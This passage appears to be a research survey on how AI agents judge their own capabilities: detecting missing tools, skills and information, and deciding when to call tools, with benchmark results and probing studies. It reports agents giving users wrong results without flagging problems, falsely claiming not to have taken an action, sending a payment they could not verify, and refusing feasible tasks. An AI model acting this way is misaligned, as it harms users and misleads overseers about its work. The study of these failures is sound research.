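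The prompt also lists extracting, filtering, sorting and summarising information as things the model can do without code, regardless of how much information there is or how reliable the model has proved to be. A model that gets one date in three wrong when it reads a long transcript would therefore still count extracting dates as something it can do. It would identify an unreliable skill like this as a gap only if it decided that the step needed exact, rule-based results, which the prompt allows as a reason to build a tool.

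Some of the prompt's instructions conflict. Under the rules, the model should do counting and simple arithmetic itself, but the examples of good tools include one that counts the even numbers in a list and another that calculates a percentage. A model could reasonably classify the same step either way, depending on whether it gave more weight to the rules or the examples.

The prompt in *Beyond Confidence* is more neutral, since it tells the model that solving the task and abstaining are both valid. A prompt could also encourage the model to report gaps by asking it to list anything it might lack, which would probably catch more gaps but also raise more false alarms. None of these wordings gives the model new information about its abilities, so they may mainly change how readily it reports a gap. Similarly, some models in the contract experiment became more selective without judging tasks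 any better.

The best wording therefore depends on the agent's situation. An instruction to create tools only as a last resort makes sense if tools are hard to build and a failed attempt does little harm. If a failure could corrupt a customer's records, the agent should report possible gaps much more readily. Cheng and colleagues tested their system with several components removed, but none of those tests varied the wording of this prompt.

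### The circularity objection

One objection to this technique is that it relies on the judgement it is meant to correct. A model that overestimates its abilities is likely to do so again when a prompt asks whether they are sufficient for the task.

One reply is that comparing a task with a list of tools is easier than estimating a chance of success. A model can detect that it can't fetch a transcript by checking that the task requires one and that no listed tool can fetch it, without estimating how often it fails at similar tasks. This reply works well for missing tools, the gaps Alita is designed to fill.

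The reply is weaker for skills. Cheng and colleagues' prompt first asks the model to check whether it can do something itself, which it can't determine from a list. The model also has to work out what the task requires, because it can't look for a tool if it doesn't realise it needs one. In the phone-booth task, a list of tools would only have helped if the model had realised that it needed to merge repeated sightings.

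A biased judgement can still be useful if the model's estimates rank tasks well, because a stricter cut-off can then correct for the bias. This requires a probability or rating for each task. In Cheng and colleagues' prompt, the model answers the question of whether new tools are needed with only a yes or no, so the system has no cut-off to adjust.

Some later systems avoid much of the circularity by asking the model less about itself. The laboratory robot's library contains only skills that have passed tests, and people check its list of requirements. In the scientific agent that Tang and colleagues built, a rule learned from past results decides when to look beyond the known tools. This rule did better than a language model making the same decision, and it also beat a fixed threshold. Beating the threshold suggests that learning from results helped, and that the rule didn't do better only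 because the language model was a weak alternative.

### What Alita's results show

GAIA's questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Alita, running on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, correctly answered 124 of the 165 validation questions (75.15%) on its first attempt. When the researchers ran it three times and counted the best answer to each question, it scored 87.27%. Alita was at the top of the GAIA leaderboard at the time. OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial research agent, scored 67.36% on a single attempt.

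These scores are for the whole system, and the main text of the paper doesn't report a test with only the self-assessment step removed. Comparing Alita with other systems doesn't isolate the step's effect either, because the systems differ in many ways, including the models they use. For example, Open Deep Research, the open-source agent on which Qiu and colleagues based much of Alita, scores 55.15% in the paper's main comparison but 27.88% in a later test with GPT-4o.

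The paper's other experiments come closer, because each of them keeps the model the same.

| Model | Change to the agent | GAIA score before | GAIA score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Give Open Deep Research the tools Alita built | 27.88% | 33.94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Give Open Deep Research the tools Alita built | 21.82% | 29.09% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Replace Open Deep Research with Alita | 21.82% | 43.64% |

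The first two rows show that Alita's tools are useful to other agents. But those agents received finished tools and didn't have to work out what was missing. Alita had also built the tools while answering GAIA questions with stronger models, so the results may overstate how useful the tools would be for new questions.

The last row is the best evidence for Alita's design, since the score doubled with the same small model, a larger gain than the ready-made tools produced. But replacing the whole agent added the brainstorming prompt, the search for code, the script-writing and the testing all at once, so an agent without the brainstorming prompt might do just as well.

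Later work hasn't clearly filled this gap. When Cheng and colleagues removed tool creation from their own system, its GAIA score fell from 76.31% to 21.69%, while its score on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, hardly changed (94.31% to 94.10%). So the ability to build tools matters enormously for some tasks and very little for others. But an agent that can't build tools has no use for a prompt that asks which ones to build, so the test says little about the prompt. (The 76.31% is a plain average of the scores for GAIA's three difficulty levels. Counting each question equally would give about 81%, so the real drop was probably larger.)

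Cheng and colleagues also list Alita among the systems they compared with theirs, but this isn't an independent replication. They report that they used an unofficial version because the official code was unavailable, and that all the systems ran on GPT-5-chat. Yet the GAIA scores they give for Alita are identical, at every difficulty level, to those Qiu and colleagues had published for Alita with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

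*Alita-G* (2025), a successor to Alita, raised the first-attempt GAIA score to 83.03%. It turns a general agent into a specialist by converting tools the agent built for particular tasks into reusable ones, then retrieving the relevant ones for each new task. Because Alita-G adds these reusable tools, its higher score isn't evidence of better self-assessment.

A direct test would keep Alita's search, coding and testing components and compare three versions of the agent. One would use the brainstorming prompt, another would let the manager decide when to build a tool as it worked, and the last would propose a new tool for every task. Researchers would need to record each version's final score, the gaps it missed and the unnecessary tools it built.

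The nearest existing test comes from Tang and colleagues, whose agent writes a request for each tool a task requires. The agent's performance fell substantially when they removed this step, and it also fell when they replaced the requests with a reworded version of the original question. This is good evidence that listing what a task needs helps an agent find tools. But they had created the test questions by choosing a chain of compatible tools and having a model write a question to fit it, so each question came with a known set of tools that could solve it. The requests also describe what the task needs, not what the model can do, so the result supports listing requirements more than asking a model whether it can do the job.

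## Whether the prompts find what is missing

Asking a model before a task what it lacks is useful only if the answer is right, and that depends on what is missing. The best models of early 2026 usually noticed when a tool was missing but were worse at noticing missing information. Missing skill is the hardest to detect by asking, and several small models claimed they could do almost everything.

### Missing skills

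In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues told models to choose between solving a question, if they believed they could, and delegating it, if they believed it required a more powerful model. The models explained their choice but didn't attempt the question at that point.

To measure each model's actual ability, the researchers separately had it answer every question five times. In maths, where answers are hard to guess, a question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right. The science questions had about ten options each, so the researchers required at least three right answers. A model that guesses at random among ten options has a 41% chance of getting at least one right answer in five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵), but less than a 1% chance of getting at least three.

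The maths rule understates a model's overconfidence, because a question that the model solves on only 20% of attempts still has a 67% chance of counting as solvable.

The researchers couldn't simply count correct choices, because that would flatter a model that never delegates. If it can solve 75 of 100 questions and chooses to solve them all, 75% of its choices are correct, but it has found none of the gaps. They used macro-F1 instead. For each of the two choices, precision *P* is how often the model was right when it made that choice, and recall *R* is the share of questions needing that choice on which it made it. Then

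F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for solving and the F1 for delegating. The model that solves everything gets 0.86 for solving and 0 for delegating, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. The untrained models scored as follows.

| Model | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.55 |
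| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Qwen3-4B would have scored 0.43 on maths and 0.41 on science by always choosing to solve, so its choices between solving and delegating were of very little use. If it had chosen at random, but delegated about as often as it should, it would have scored 0.47 on maths and 0.50 on science. The larger Qwen models did no better.

OLMo2-7B did much better on maths, but possibly only because it recognised hard types of question. The test mixed 300 school word problems with 100 competition problems and 90 from the AIME, an invitational exam. The researchers shuffled a trained version's delegation choices within each source, which kept the number delegated from each but removed any link to particular questions. The shuffled choices still scored 0.83 on average, so the untrained model's 0.74 doesn't show that it could tell which individual problems it would fail.

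The untrained models were no more cautious about code. Given 722 Python problems, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B delegated at most two, although they solved only 8% and 17% of the problems in the hardest group. In maths, the option to delegate barely helped Qwen3-4B, which got 69% of the questions right by itself and 70% when it could pass questions to a much larger model. Sending every question to the larger model would have got 86% right.

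The researchers tried only one wording of the solve-or-delegate prompt on untrained models, and they note that another might work better. They also tried asking the models whether they could answer correctly, measuring the probability of a "yes", and choosing the best cut-off using other questions. On science, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.42 to 0.53 and OLMo2-7B's from 0.55 to 0.63. On maths, it barely changed Qwen's score and lowered OLMo's from 0.74 to 0.55. Training the models to assess themselves helped much more.

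### Missing tools

A missing tool should be easier to notice than a missing skill. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice a missing tool, using 575 queries that required real online tools. They removed a necessary tool from the list, then asked the model whether it could answer using its own knowledge, its remaining tools or both. "No" meant the model would skip the query, and "I don't know" meant it was unsure but would still try. Both answers counted as noticing the missing tool.

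The researchers separated tools that a person could easily replace, such as one that tells a joke, from those a person couldn't, such as a rocket simulator. The table shows three of the six models.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing: model reported a gap or doubt | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Hard-to-replace tool missing: model noticed | 85% | 9% | 5% |
| Hard-to-replace tool missing: model completed the task | 9% | 11% | 6% |
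| Easily replaced tool missing: model noticed | 54% | 3% | 0% |
| Easily replaced tool missing: model completed the task | 41% | 44% | 23% |

Claude's answers were good enough to be useful. By the inequality in the previous section, a prompt that detects 85% of gaps and has a 6% false-alarm rate makes an agent's judgement more accurate if more than about 7% of its tasks lack such a tool. GPT-4o gave no false alarms but missed nearly all the gaps.

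But noticing that a tool was missing didn't help Claude complete the task. It said "no" to only 9% of the queries that lacked a hard-to-replace tool and "I don't know" to about 76%, so it usually went ahead despite the uncertainty. When Treviño and colleagues let it ask a person for help, it did so on 27% of these queries and completed 7%. A person can't replace some of these tools, such as one that simulates a rocket launch. Noticing the gap is more useful for an agent like Alita, which can try to build the missing tool.

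The models noticed easily replaced tools less often. The researchers suggest that simple functions fool a model into thinking it has what it needs. The wording of the question offers another explanation, since it let the model count its own knowledge. A model without a joke tool can still tell a joke, so "yes" may be the right answer. The higher completion rates support this, but GPT-4o noticed a gap in only 3% of these queries and failed 56%, so it must have missed many real ones. (The paper separately reports that GPT-4o said "yes" and then succeeded on just 1% of them. This doesn't fit its other figures, so it is unclear how many of the "yes" answers were right.)

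Models also often missed such gaps on two other benchmarks. On ToolBeHonest, leading models scored only 37% to 45% at recognising tasks that their tools couldn't solve, according to *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tested whether models know when to call a tool, when to ask the user a question and when to admit that their tools can't provide the answer, and found that leading models had significant room for improvement. Its test set has 3,652 multiple-choice examples and another 300 for a language model to judge, according to *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a study of how reasoning models choose these actions. Separating the possible responses is useful because an agent can't tell from a plain "no" whether to look for a tool or ask the user.

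Newer models do much better. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. One task in each pair was feasible. The other differed by a single change, such as removing a tool, that should have made the agent stop or ask for clarification. An agent scored only if it handled both tasks correctly, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero. The table shows the percentage of pairs that agents got right for four kinds of change.

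| Model | Tool missing | Detail missing | Tool fails during task | Evidence conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 69 | 49 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80 | 55 | 66 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75 | 61 | 76 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 | 52 | 41 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 44 | 62 | 17 |
| Average of all 17 | 67 | 51 | 56 | 28 |

Each column covers only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences mean little. Still, missing tools were the easiest problem on average. In the pairs where they had handled the feasible task correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always stopped when a tool was missing.

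This test measured what the agents did, rather than how they answered a question about their abilities. It is relevant to the third premise of the argument for asking first, that the agent's answer is more accurate than what it would otherwise assume. If the best agents already stop when a tool is missing, a self-assessment prompt adds less.

Results for the same family of models can vary a lot between tests. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write a complete plan before acting, and removed a necessary tool from 100 of the tasks. GPT-5 refused 75% of these, Gemini 3 Pro 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%. Claude's low figure is surprising, since an older Claude model noticed most of the missing tools when Treviño and colleagues asked it directly. Perhaps models asked for a plan tend to produce one whether or not their tools are sufficient, while a direct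 question makes them check. But GPT-4o noticed 9% of hard-to-replace tools when asked directly and refused 30% of the planning tasks. To find out whether the direct question helps, researchers would need to give the same model the same tasks with and without it.

### Missing information

Treviño and colleagues also removed details from queries, for example by changing "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" to "What is the weather?" Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 42% of these omissions and GPT-4o detected 18%. In tests by Liu and colleagues, missing or unclear information was also about one and a half times as hard for agents to handle as missing or broken tools. In the planning tests, GPT-5 and the Gemini models refused fewer tasks with missing information than with missing tools, but several weaker models did the reverse.

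One reason information is harder to check may be that a model can fill in a plausible detail and continue. This can be reasonable, as when a user asks how "the stock" is performing today without naming a company and the model reports the S&P 500. GPT-4o said it had enough information and then succeeded on 33% of the incomplete queries. But if someone asks for a translation of "my name", an agent that doesn't know the name may translate those two words instead.

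A missing detail, unlike most missing tools, is easy to supply once the agent asks for it. When models could ask a person for help, Claude's success rate on the incomplete queries rose from 31% to 61%, and GPT-4o's rose from 36% to 61%. Both models asked for help on about 60% of these queries, more often than they had noticed a gap when questioned beforehand. Letting an agent ask the user during the task may therefore work better than asking the agent in advance whether it has enough information.

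### Do models keep to their own limits?

If models can identify their limits, they should describe them consistently. *Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) tested whether five models kept to limits they had set themselves. Each model wrote 450 tasks it labeled feasible and 450 it labeled infeasible for reasons such as missing context or too much computation. It later received 800 of these tasks in new prompts and had to answer each one or explain why it was infeasible.

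The researchers measured how often the two judgements agreed, and for an infeasible task the reason also had to match. The best score was 80%, which GPT-4o reached with a prompt that encouraged careful analysis and Mistral Large reached with a plain prompt. Averaged over both prompts, the five models scored between 71% and 78%.

Leading models were inconsistent at least 20% of the time, according to the paper's main text. The abstract reverses this result by describing them as "not sure of their own capabilities more than 80% of the time".

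The study also didn't check whether the models could do the tasks, so a model that wrongly classed a problem as one it could solve both times would count as consistent. Some disagreements may also have arisen because a model tried to write an impossible task but produced an easy one.

To see which way the models changed their minds, Kale and Nadadur calculated a "confidence balance". If *O* is the share of supposedly feasible tasks that a model later called infeasible, and *C* is the share of supposedly infeasible tasks that it later answered, then

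confidence balance = (*O* − *C*) / max(*O*, *C*)

Positive values mean the model expected to be able to do more than it later thought it could. For tasks about the limits of skill and computation, the overall balance was 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. However, the balance measures the direction of the changes, not their size. If *O* is only 2% and *C* is zero, the balance is 1. GPT-4o scored 1 on these tasks even though it agreed with itself 88% of the time.

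For missing context, the overall balance was −0.35, because most of the models went on to answer tasks that they themselves had written to be unanswerable. Models also confused missing context with a limit on their own abilities, which accounted for about half of the cases where GPT-4o and Mistral Large gave a different reason the second time. An agent that makes this mistake might try to build a tool when it only needs to ask the user a question.

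In a follow-up, *Mirage of Mastery* (Kale, 2026), four models wrote science, technology, engineering and medical problems they were confident they could solve. Kale then changed the problems by swapping technical terms for equivalent ones, translating the instructions into another language and altering the numbers by about 15%. Experts removed versions that had become harder or no longer made sense. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 46% of the altered problems as infeasible, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 classified 79% that way.

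Kale concludes that the models' original confidence came from memorised problems. This would fit the idea that models judge a task by how familiar it looks, since the changes made the problems look less familiar without making them harder. But some of the change in the models' answers may come from the second prompt, which explicitly offered "infeasible" as an answer. The study doesn't report how often models gave that answer to unaltered problems under the same prompt. If the models could solve the altered problems, their later doubt was the mistake, not their original confidence.

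### The cost of each mistake

When an agent misses a gap, it may fail at the task or invent a result. Across all the tasks where Liu and colleagues' agents should have stopped, they stopped and explained why in about 60% of runs. In 20%, they carried on and gave the user a wrong result as if nothing were wrong. In 18%, they didn't take the harmful action but never told the user about the problem. In about 3%, they took the action and then claimed they hadn't.

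An agent may also notice that something it needs is missing and proceed regardless. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that they had no tool for verifying a bank transfer, then sent $500 anyway. A self-assessment prompt wouldn't prevent this mistake unless something outside the model, such as a rule in the agent's software, blocked the transfer.

A false gap may also lead an agent to refuse a feasible task, ask an unnecessary question or build a tool it doesn't need. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both handled about 59% of all the pairs correctly. Opus handled 77% of the feasible tasks correctly and 79% of those where it should have stopped, while Gemini handled 91% and 65%, respectively. Gemini would suit work where mistakes are easy to undo, and Opus would be safer with payments. Not every failure on a feasible task was a false gap, since an agent could also try the task and get it wrong.

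Unneeded tools can also interfere with later work. Sun, Wang and colleagues added two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the ones a task required. When models had to write a full plan in advance, the share of correct plans fell from 77% to 55% for GPT-5 and from 79% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The effect was much smaller when models chose one step at a time. An agent that builds a tool for every gap it imagines could end up with a similarly cluttered list, especially if it saves the tools for reuse, as Alita does.

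Even when a model correctly says it can't do a task, that answer may not be useful. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B got 49% of science answers wrong, but delegating to a model with 32 billion parameters could have improved accuracy by at most 30 percentage points, because the larger model often failed as well. An agent deciding whether to seek help needs to estimate how much the help would improve its chances, and asking it only about its own ability doesn't provide that estimate.

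### Which gaps need a trial

Asking in advance works best for missing tools, which a model can find by checking each step's requirements against its list of tools. For missing skills, a trial is much more informative. Yang and colleagues had untrained models answer the same question three times and used how well the answers agreed to decide whether to delegate. This raised Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 from 0.51 to 0.78 on maths and from 0.42 to 0.76 on science. OLMo2-7B's rose from 0.74 to 0.81 on maths and from 0.55 to 0.71 on science. The method doesn't depend on the model's opinion of itself, but it needs several attempts and answers that are easy to compare, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. An agent might run a similar trial by extracting the dates from one page of a long document and checking them before processing the rest.

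Some problems appear only once the work has begun, such as a tool that stops responding or two records that contradict each other. Even then, agents don't always act on them. In 74% of the failures that Liu and colleagues recorded in these situations, the agent had already received the warning in a tool's output. The order of the steps also matters. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. A trial should therefore begin with steps the agent can undo, such as looking for a replacement flight before cancelling the original.

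A trial is less helpful for finding missing information, because a tool can still run on a wrong guess. Translating "my name" produces no error message, for example, and only the user can supply the name. A prompt can have the model list every detail its tools require and mark which ones the user supplied, but the agent must then ask the user for the rest.

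## Using self-assessment to decide when to call a tool

An agent that has the right tool must still decide whether to use it. Searching the web for the capital of France wastes time and money, while multiplying two large numbers without a calculator risks a mistake. A simple rule gives the best choice if the agent knows its chances of success with and without the tool. In tests, models often called tools they didn't need and skipped ones they did. Their answers when asked whether they needed a tool were a poor guide to their actual need, and asking changed what they did next.

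### The decision rule

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth nothing. The model succeeds with probability *p* by itself and with probability *q* when it uses the tool, and a call costs *c* on the same scale. Answering alone is worth *p* on average and calling is worth *q* − *c*, so the model should call the tool when

*q* − *c* > *p*

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, each tool call deducts 0.10, and calling the tool leads to the right answer 95% of the time. Calling the tool then earns 0.85 on average, so a model should answer alone only if its chance of being right is above 0.85. A model that estimates its chance at 0.90 will answer alone, but if its true chance is 0.60, it loses an average of 0.25 by not calling the tool. An unneeded call can lose at most 0.15 on average, while a missed call can lose up to 0.85. Overconfidence is therefore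 the more harmful error when a tool is reliable and the deduction for calling it is small.

If a model overestimates its chance of answering correctly by the same amount on every question, raising the threshold by that amount fixes the problem. Suppose the model should call a tool when its chance is below 0.85. Its true chance is 0.80 on half of its questions and 0.90 on the rest, but it estimates 0.90 and 1.00. It therefore never calls the tool, although it should for the harder half. Raising the threshold to 0.95 corrects every choice.

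Now suppose the model estimates 0.95 for every question. Whatever the threshold, it will then either always call the tool or never call it. Both policies average 0.85, compared with 0.875 for calling the tool only on the right questions. For this decision, as for choosing which tasks to attempt, discrimination matters more than calibration.

The rule also depends on *q*, so the model has to judge the tool as well as itself. Even a perfect calculator gives a low *q* if the model enters the wrong sum or misreads the result. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave Llama 3.2 3B a calculator for word problems with large numbers. When the model could choose when to call the calculator, it did so on 97% of the problems and got 2% right. When the researchers limited calls to 20% of the problems, the model got 14% right.

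The rule has several published forms. *ToolGate* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1966 on the value of information, which holds that evidence is worth seeking only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write it as

P(right with the tool) − P(right from memory) > (λ/R) · (cost of the tool − cost of memory)

where R is the reward for a right answer and λ sets how much costs matter. If R is 1 and answering from memory is free, this is the rule above, with *c* equal to λ times the cost of the tool.

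The rule is hard to apply. *ToolGate* notes that a single run can't reveal the exact value of a call, because it shows the outcome either with the call or without it, but not both. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that an agent can be overconfident that a call is warranted and underconfident in its final answer, or the reverse, so one correction can't fix both.

### Should agents call tools only when they must?

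A stricter view leaves *q* and *c* out altogether. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that an agent should use an external tool only when "epistemically necessary", meaning that it can't complete the task reliably by reasoning over what it already has. Their example of a decision rule compares the agent's estimate of its own chances with a threshold α:

if *p* ≥ α, reason internally; if *p* < α, call an external tool

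Different agents can have different thresholds, depending on how much risk they should take or the conditions they work under.

Wang and colleagues' main argument for the rule is that unnecessary calls stop a model from improving, not that they waste money. Training often rewards only the final answer, and calling a dependable tool is the safest way to get that reward. A model that always calls the tool gets little practice at solving the problem itself, so training does little to strengthen its reasoning.

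One objection is that the rule doesn't account for how good the tool is. Suppose α is 0.85, the model's true chance of answering correctly is 0.90, and a free tool would raise it to 0.99. Under the rule, the model answers alone and makes nine more errors in every hundred answers than it would with the tool. If the model's chance is 0.30 and the tool would lower it to 0.20, the model still calls the tool. Setting α to *q* − *c* for each tool would fix both cases, but it would turn the rule back into the one based on expected value.

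Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their position applies best when the goal is to develop the agent's intelligence, not to maximize control or speed. This makes it more persuasive for models in training. A deployed model whose weights no longer change learns nothing lasting from answering without a tool, and its user gets wrong answers more often.

Whether a model needs a search is still a useful guide to whether it should run one. Wu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 people, places and other subjects, with and without a web search, and sorted the descriptions into low, middle and high bands for factual accuracy. Of the 350 descriptions that fell short of the high band without a search, searching moved 154 up a band or more and 8 down. Of the 150 already in the high band, searching moved 48 down. Searching only for the 350 subjects that needed it would therefore have kept every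 improvement and avoided 48 of the 56 declines, though 188 of those searches would have left the description in the same band.

### Calling too much and too little

In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) use the term "tool overuse" for when a model relies on tools for a task it could solve from what it learned in training. Tool underuse is when a model answers without a tool it needs.

Zeng and colleagues looked for tool overuse on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They had each model attempt every problem eight times without tools, then separated the problems it got right at least half the time from the rest. Next, they gave each model a Python interpreter and let it decide when to use it. The table shows four of the 16 models.

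| Model | Usually right alone: accuracy without → with tool | Calls per problem | Usually wrong alone: accuracy without → with tool | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% → 95% | 0.10 | 11% → 17% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% → 86% | 0.86 | 12% → 63% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71% → 73% | 0.44 | 23% → 69% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% → 94% | 0.98 | 9% → 20% | 1.26 |

Gemini called the interpreter about as often on problems it could already solve as on those it couldn't, and Claude Haiku called it more often on the easier ones. Offering the tool also made three of the four models less accurate on the easier problems. The calls may not explain all of that drop. GPT-5.2 made only one call for every ten easy problems, so they would explain its whole drop only if about four in ten of those calls turned a right answer into a wrong one. The tool instructions alone may have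 changed how it answered.

Luck also affects the comparison, because Zeng and colleagues appear to have sorted the problems by difficulty using the same attempts that produced the scores without tools. Those scores therefore look a little too high on easy problems and too low on hard ones. This could explain some of the smaller changes but not Gemini's rise from 12% to 63%.

A finer test showed that the same model can overuse tools on some problems and underuse them on others. The researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each problem without tools. On problems that Qwen3-8B got right more than 90% of the time, it still averaged 2.2 calls when it had tools. On problems that it or Gemini almost never got right, the model often made no call.

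Even an overconfident model can overuse a tool, because it may trust the tool too much or treat calls as free. Under the decision rule, a model that is 97% sure of its answer should still call a free tool that it believes to be 99% reliable. Needless calls therefore don't prove Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that models underrate their own knowledge, which seems to contradict the evidence that most models overestimate themselves.

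Training may encourage models to call tools more often than they need to. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards only for right answers, its tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. They then continued the training with a small penalty for each call. In later tests, the model made about a third as many calls as a version trained without the penalty, and its average accuracy was only about one point lower. Wang and colleagues predicted that rewarding only right answers would lead models to use tools as a shortcut, but this result doesn't show that the model's own reasoning stopped improving.

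Newer models still have this problem. In Wu and colleagues' description task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 for factual accuracy without searching and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched for 32% of the subjects and scored 0.85, no better than without searching. Picking the better of the no-search and always-search results for each subject in hindsight would have scored 0.94. No real policy could reach 0.94, because some differences between runs are due to chance, but the gap suggests that better choices about when to search would have helped.

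### Need measured for each model

Many earlier tests labeled each question as needing a tool or not, and used the same label for all models. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured need separately for each model. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, with some randomness in its answers. A question counted as needing a tool for that model if the model got it wrong even once.

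The researchers tested two Qwen and two Llama models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 4,000 arithmetic problems, from 21 + 59 to long chains of operations, and on the 817 factual questions in TruthfulQA. Each model then answered the questions again with a calculator or a search tool available. It always chose its most probable next word, so its decisions about whether to use the tool didn't vary by chance. The table shows the percentage of all questions on which those decisions went against the model's measured need for the tool.

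| Questions | Model | Needed a tool, didn't call | Didn't need a tool, called | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 38.2 | 41.7 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 14.5 | 12.0 | 26.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1 | 8.4 | 38.5 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0 | 15.0 | 54.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3-8B | 17.9 | 13.2 | 31.1 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 18.7 | 23.1 | 41.8 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 14.9 | 30.8 |
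| | Llama 3.2 3B | 20.1 | 12.7 | 32.8 |

The models' choices about whether to call a tool went against their measured need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of TruthfulQA questions. Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator and underused search, while Qwen3-4B did the reverse. An instruction to call tools less often would therefore help a model in one subject and hurt it in the other.

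In seven of the eight rows, never calling a tool would have produced fewer mismatches than the model's own decisions did. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic. A model that never called a tool would have mismatches only on the questions where it needed one. For Qwen3-8B, that is about 14% of the arithmetic problems, compared with its actual mismatch rate of 41.7%.

But this measure doesn't reflect how much harm a mismatch does, because it counts a needless use of a free calculator as heavily as a wrong answer that the calculator would have prevented. The researchers also record that a model needed a tool if it fails even once in ten runs. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly has a 40% chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), yet with the threshold of 0.85 from the earlier example, it should answer alone.

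The share of problems counted as needing a tool also rose with the number of runs. On the arithmetic problems, it averaged 26% across the models with five runs and 35% with 15. On TruthfulQA, it rose from 23% to 31%. Because the definition concerns only what a model can do alone, a question can count as needing search even when a search would return the same popular misconception.

### From recognising a need to acting on it

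A mismatch could arise because the model doesn't internally represent the need for a tool, or because it does but doesn't act on it. To separate these cases, Cheng, Fan and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the models' activations as the models finished reading a question. One predicted whether the model needed a tool, and the other predicted whether it would call one.

They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well two sets of yes/no labels agree. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for complete disagreement:

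MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong "yes" and "no" predictions. A model can get high accuracy by always predicting the more common answer, but not a high MCC.

The need probe scored above 0.4 over large parts of most of the models on arithmetic, but in far fewer places on TruthfulQA. The action probe reached 0.4 almost everywhere on both datasets, so the activations clearly show whether a model is about to call a tool.

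The researchers then compared the two probes' directions, which were almost perpendicular in the last layers at the end of the question, where the model determines its next word. The same was true of Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model. This fits the idea that the information about need has little influence on the decision. However, perpendicular probes can still give similar readings, as with the probes for accuracy and stated confidence.

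Cheng, Fan and colleagues found more direct evidence by tracing each question through the two steps for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded whether the model needed a tool, whether the probe indicated a need, and whether the model called one. In most mismatches between need and action, the probe was right and the model did the opposite. This often happened even when the probe gave a probability close to 0 or 1, so borderline cases don't explain it. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap" and conclude that most errors arise between recognising a need and acting on it.

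### Why a probe's reading is not a belief

That conclusion assumes that the model "knows" what the probe detects, but a probe can find information that the model never uses. The researchers trained the probe on the correct labels, so it could pick up anything in the activations that correlates with needing a tool, such as the length of a sum or the number of digits. They suggest that surface features reveal the difficulty of arithmetic problems more than that of factual questions, which would explain why the probe worked better on arithmetic.

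In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a set of tasks that a model may or may not need tools to solve, from simple sums to trillion-scale ones and from questions about well-known capitals to questions about invented places. A probe predicted which tasks each of six models would fail without tools, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. On ordinary question sets, the same kind of probe scored only 0.67 to 0.80 without retraining, perhaps because it is less obvious there when a tool is needed.

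To find out how much of the need probe's signal reflected general difficulty, Sun, Liu and colleagues trained another probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones, without using any results from the model. They then used each probe to decide when Qwen3-4B should call a tool. At about 0.46 calls per task, the model answered 84.8% of tasks correctly with the need probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. This suggests that the need probe detects something specific to the model, but it also had more training examples, and they accept that it may still rely on surface cues. Ashuach and colleagues also found that, for maths, another model's activations predicted a model's success as well as its own did.

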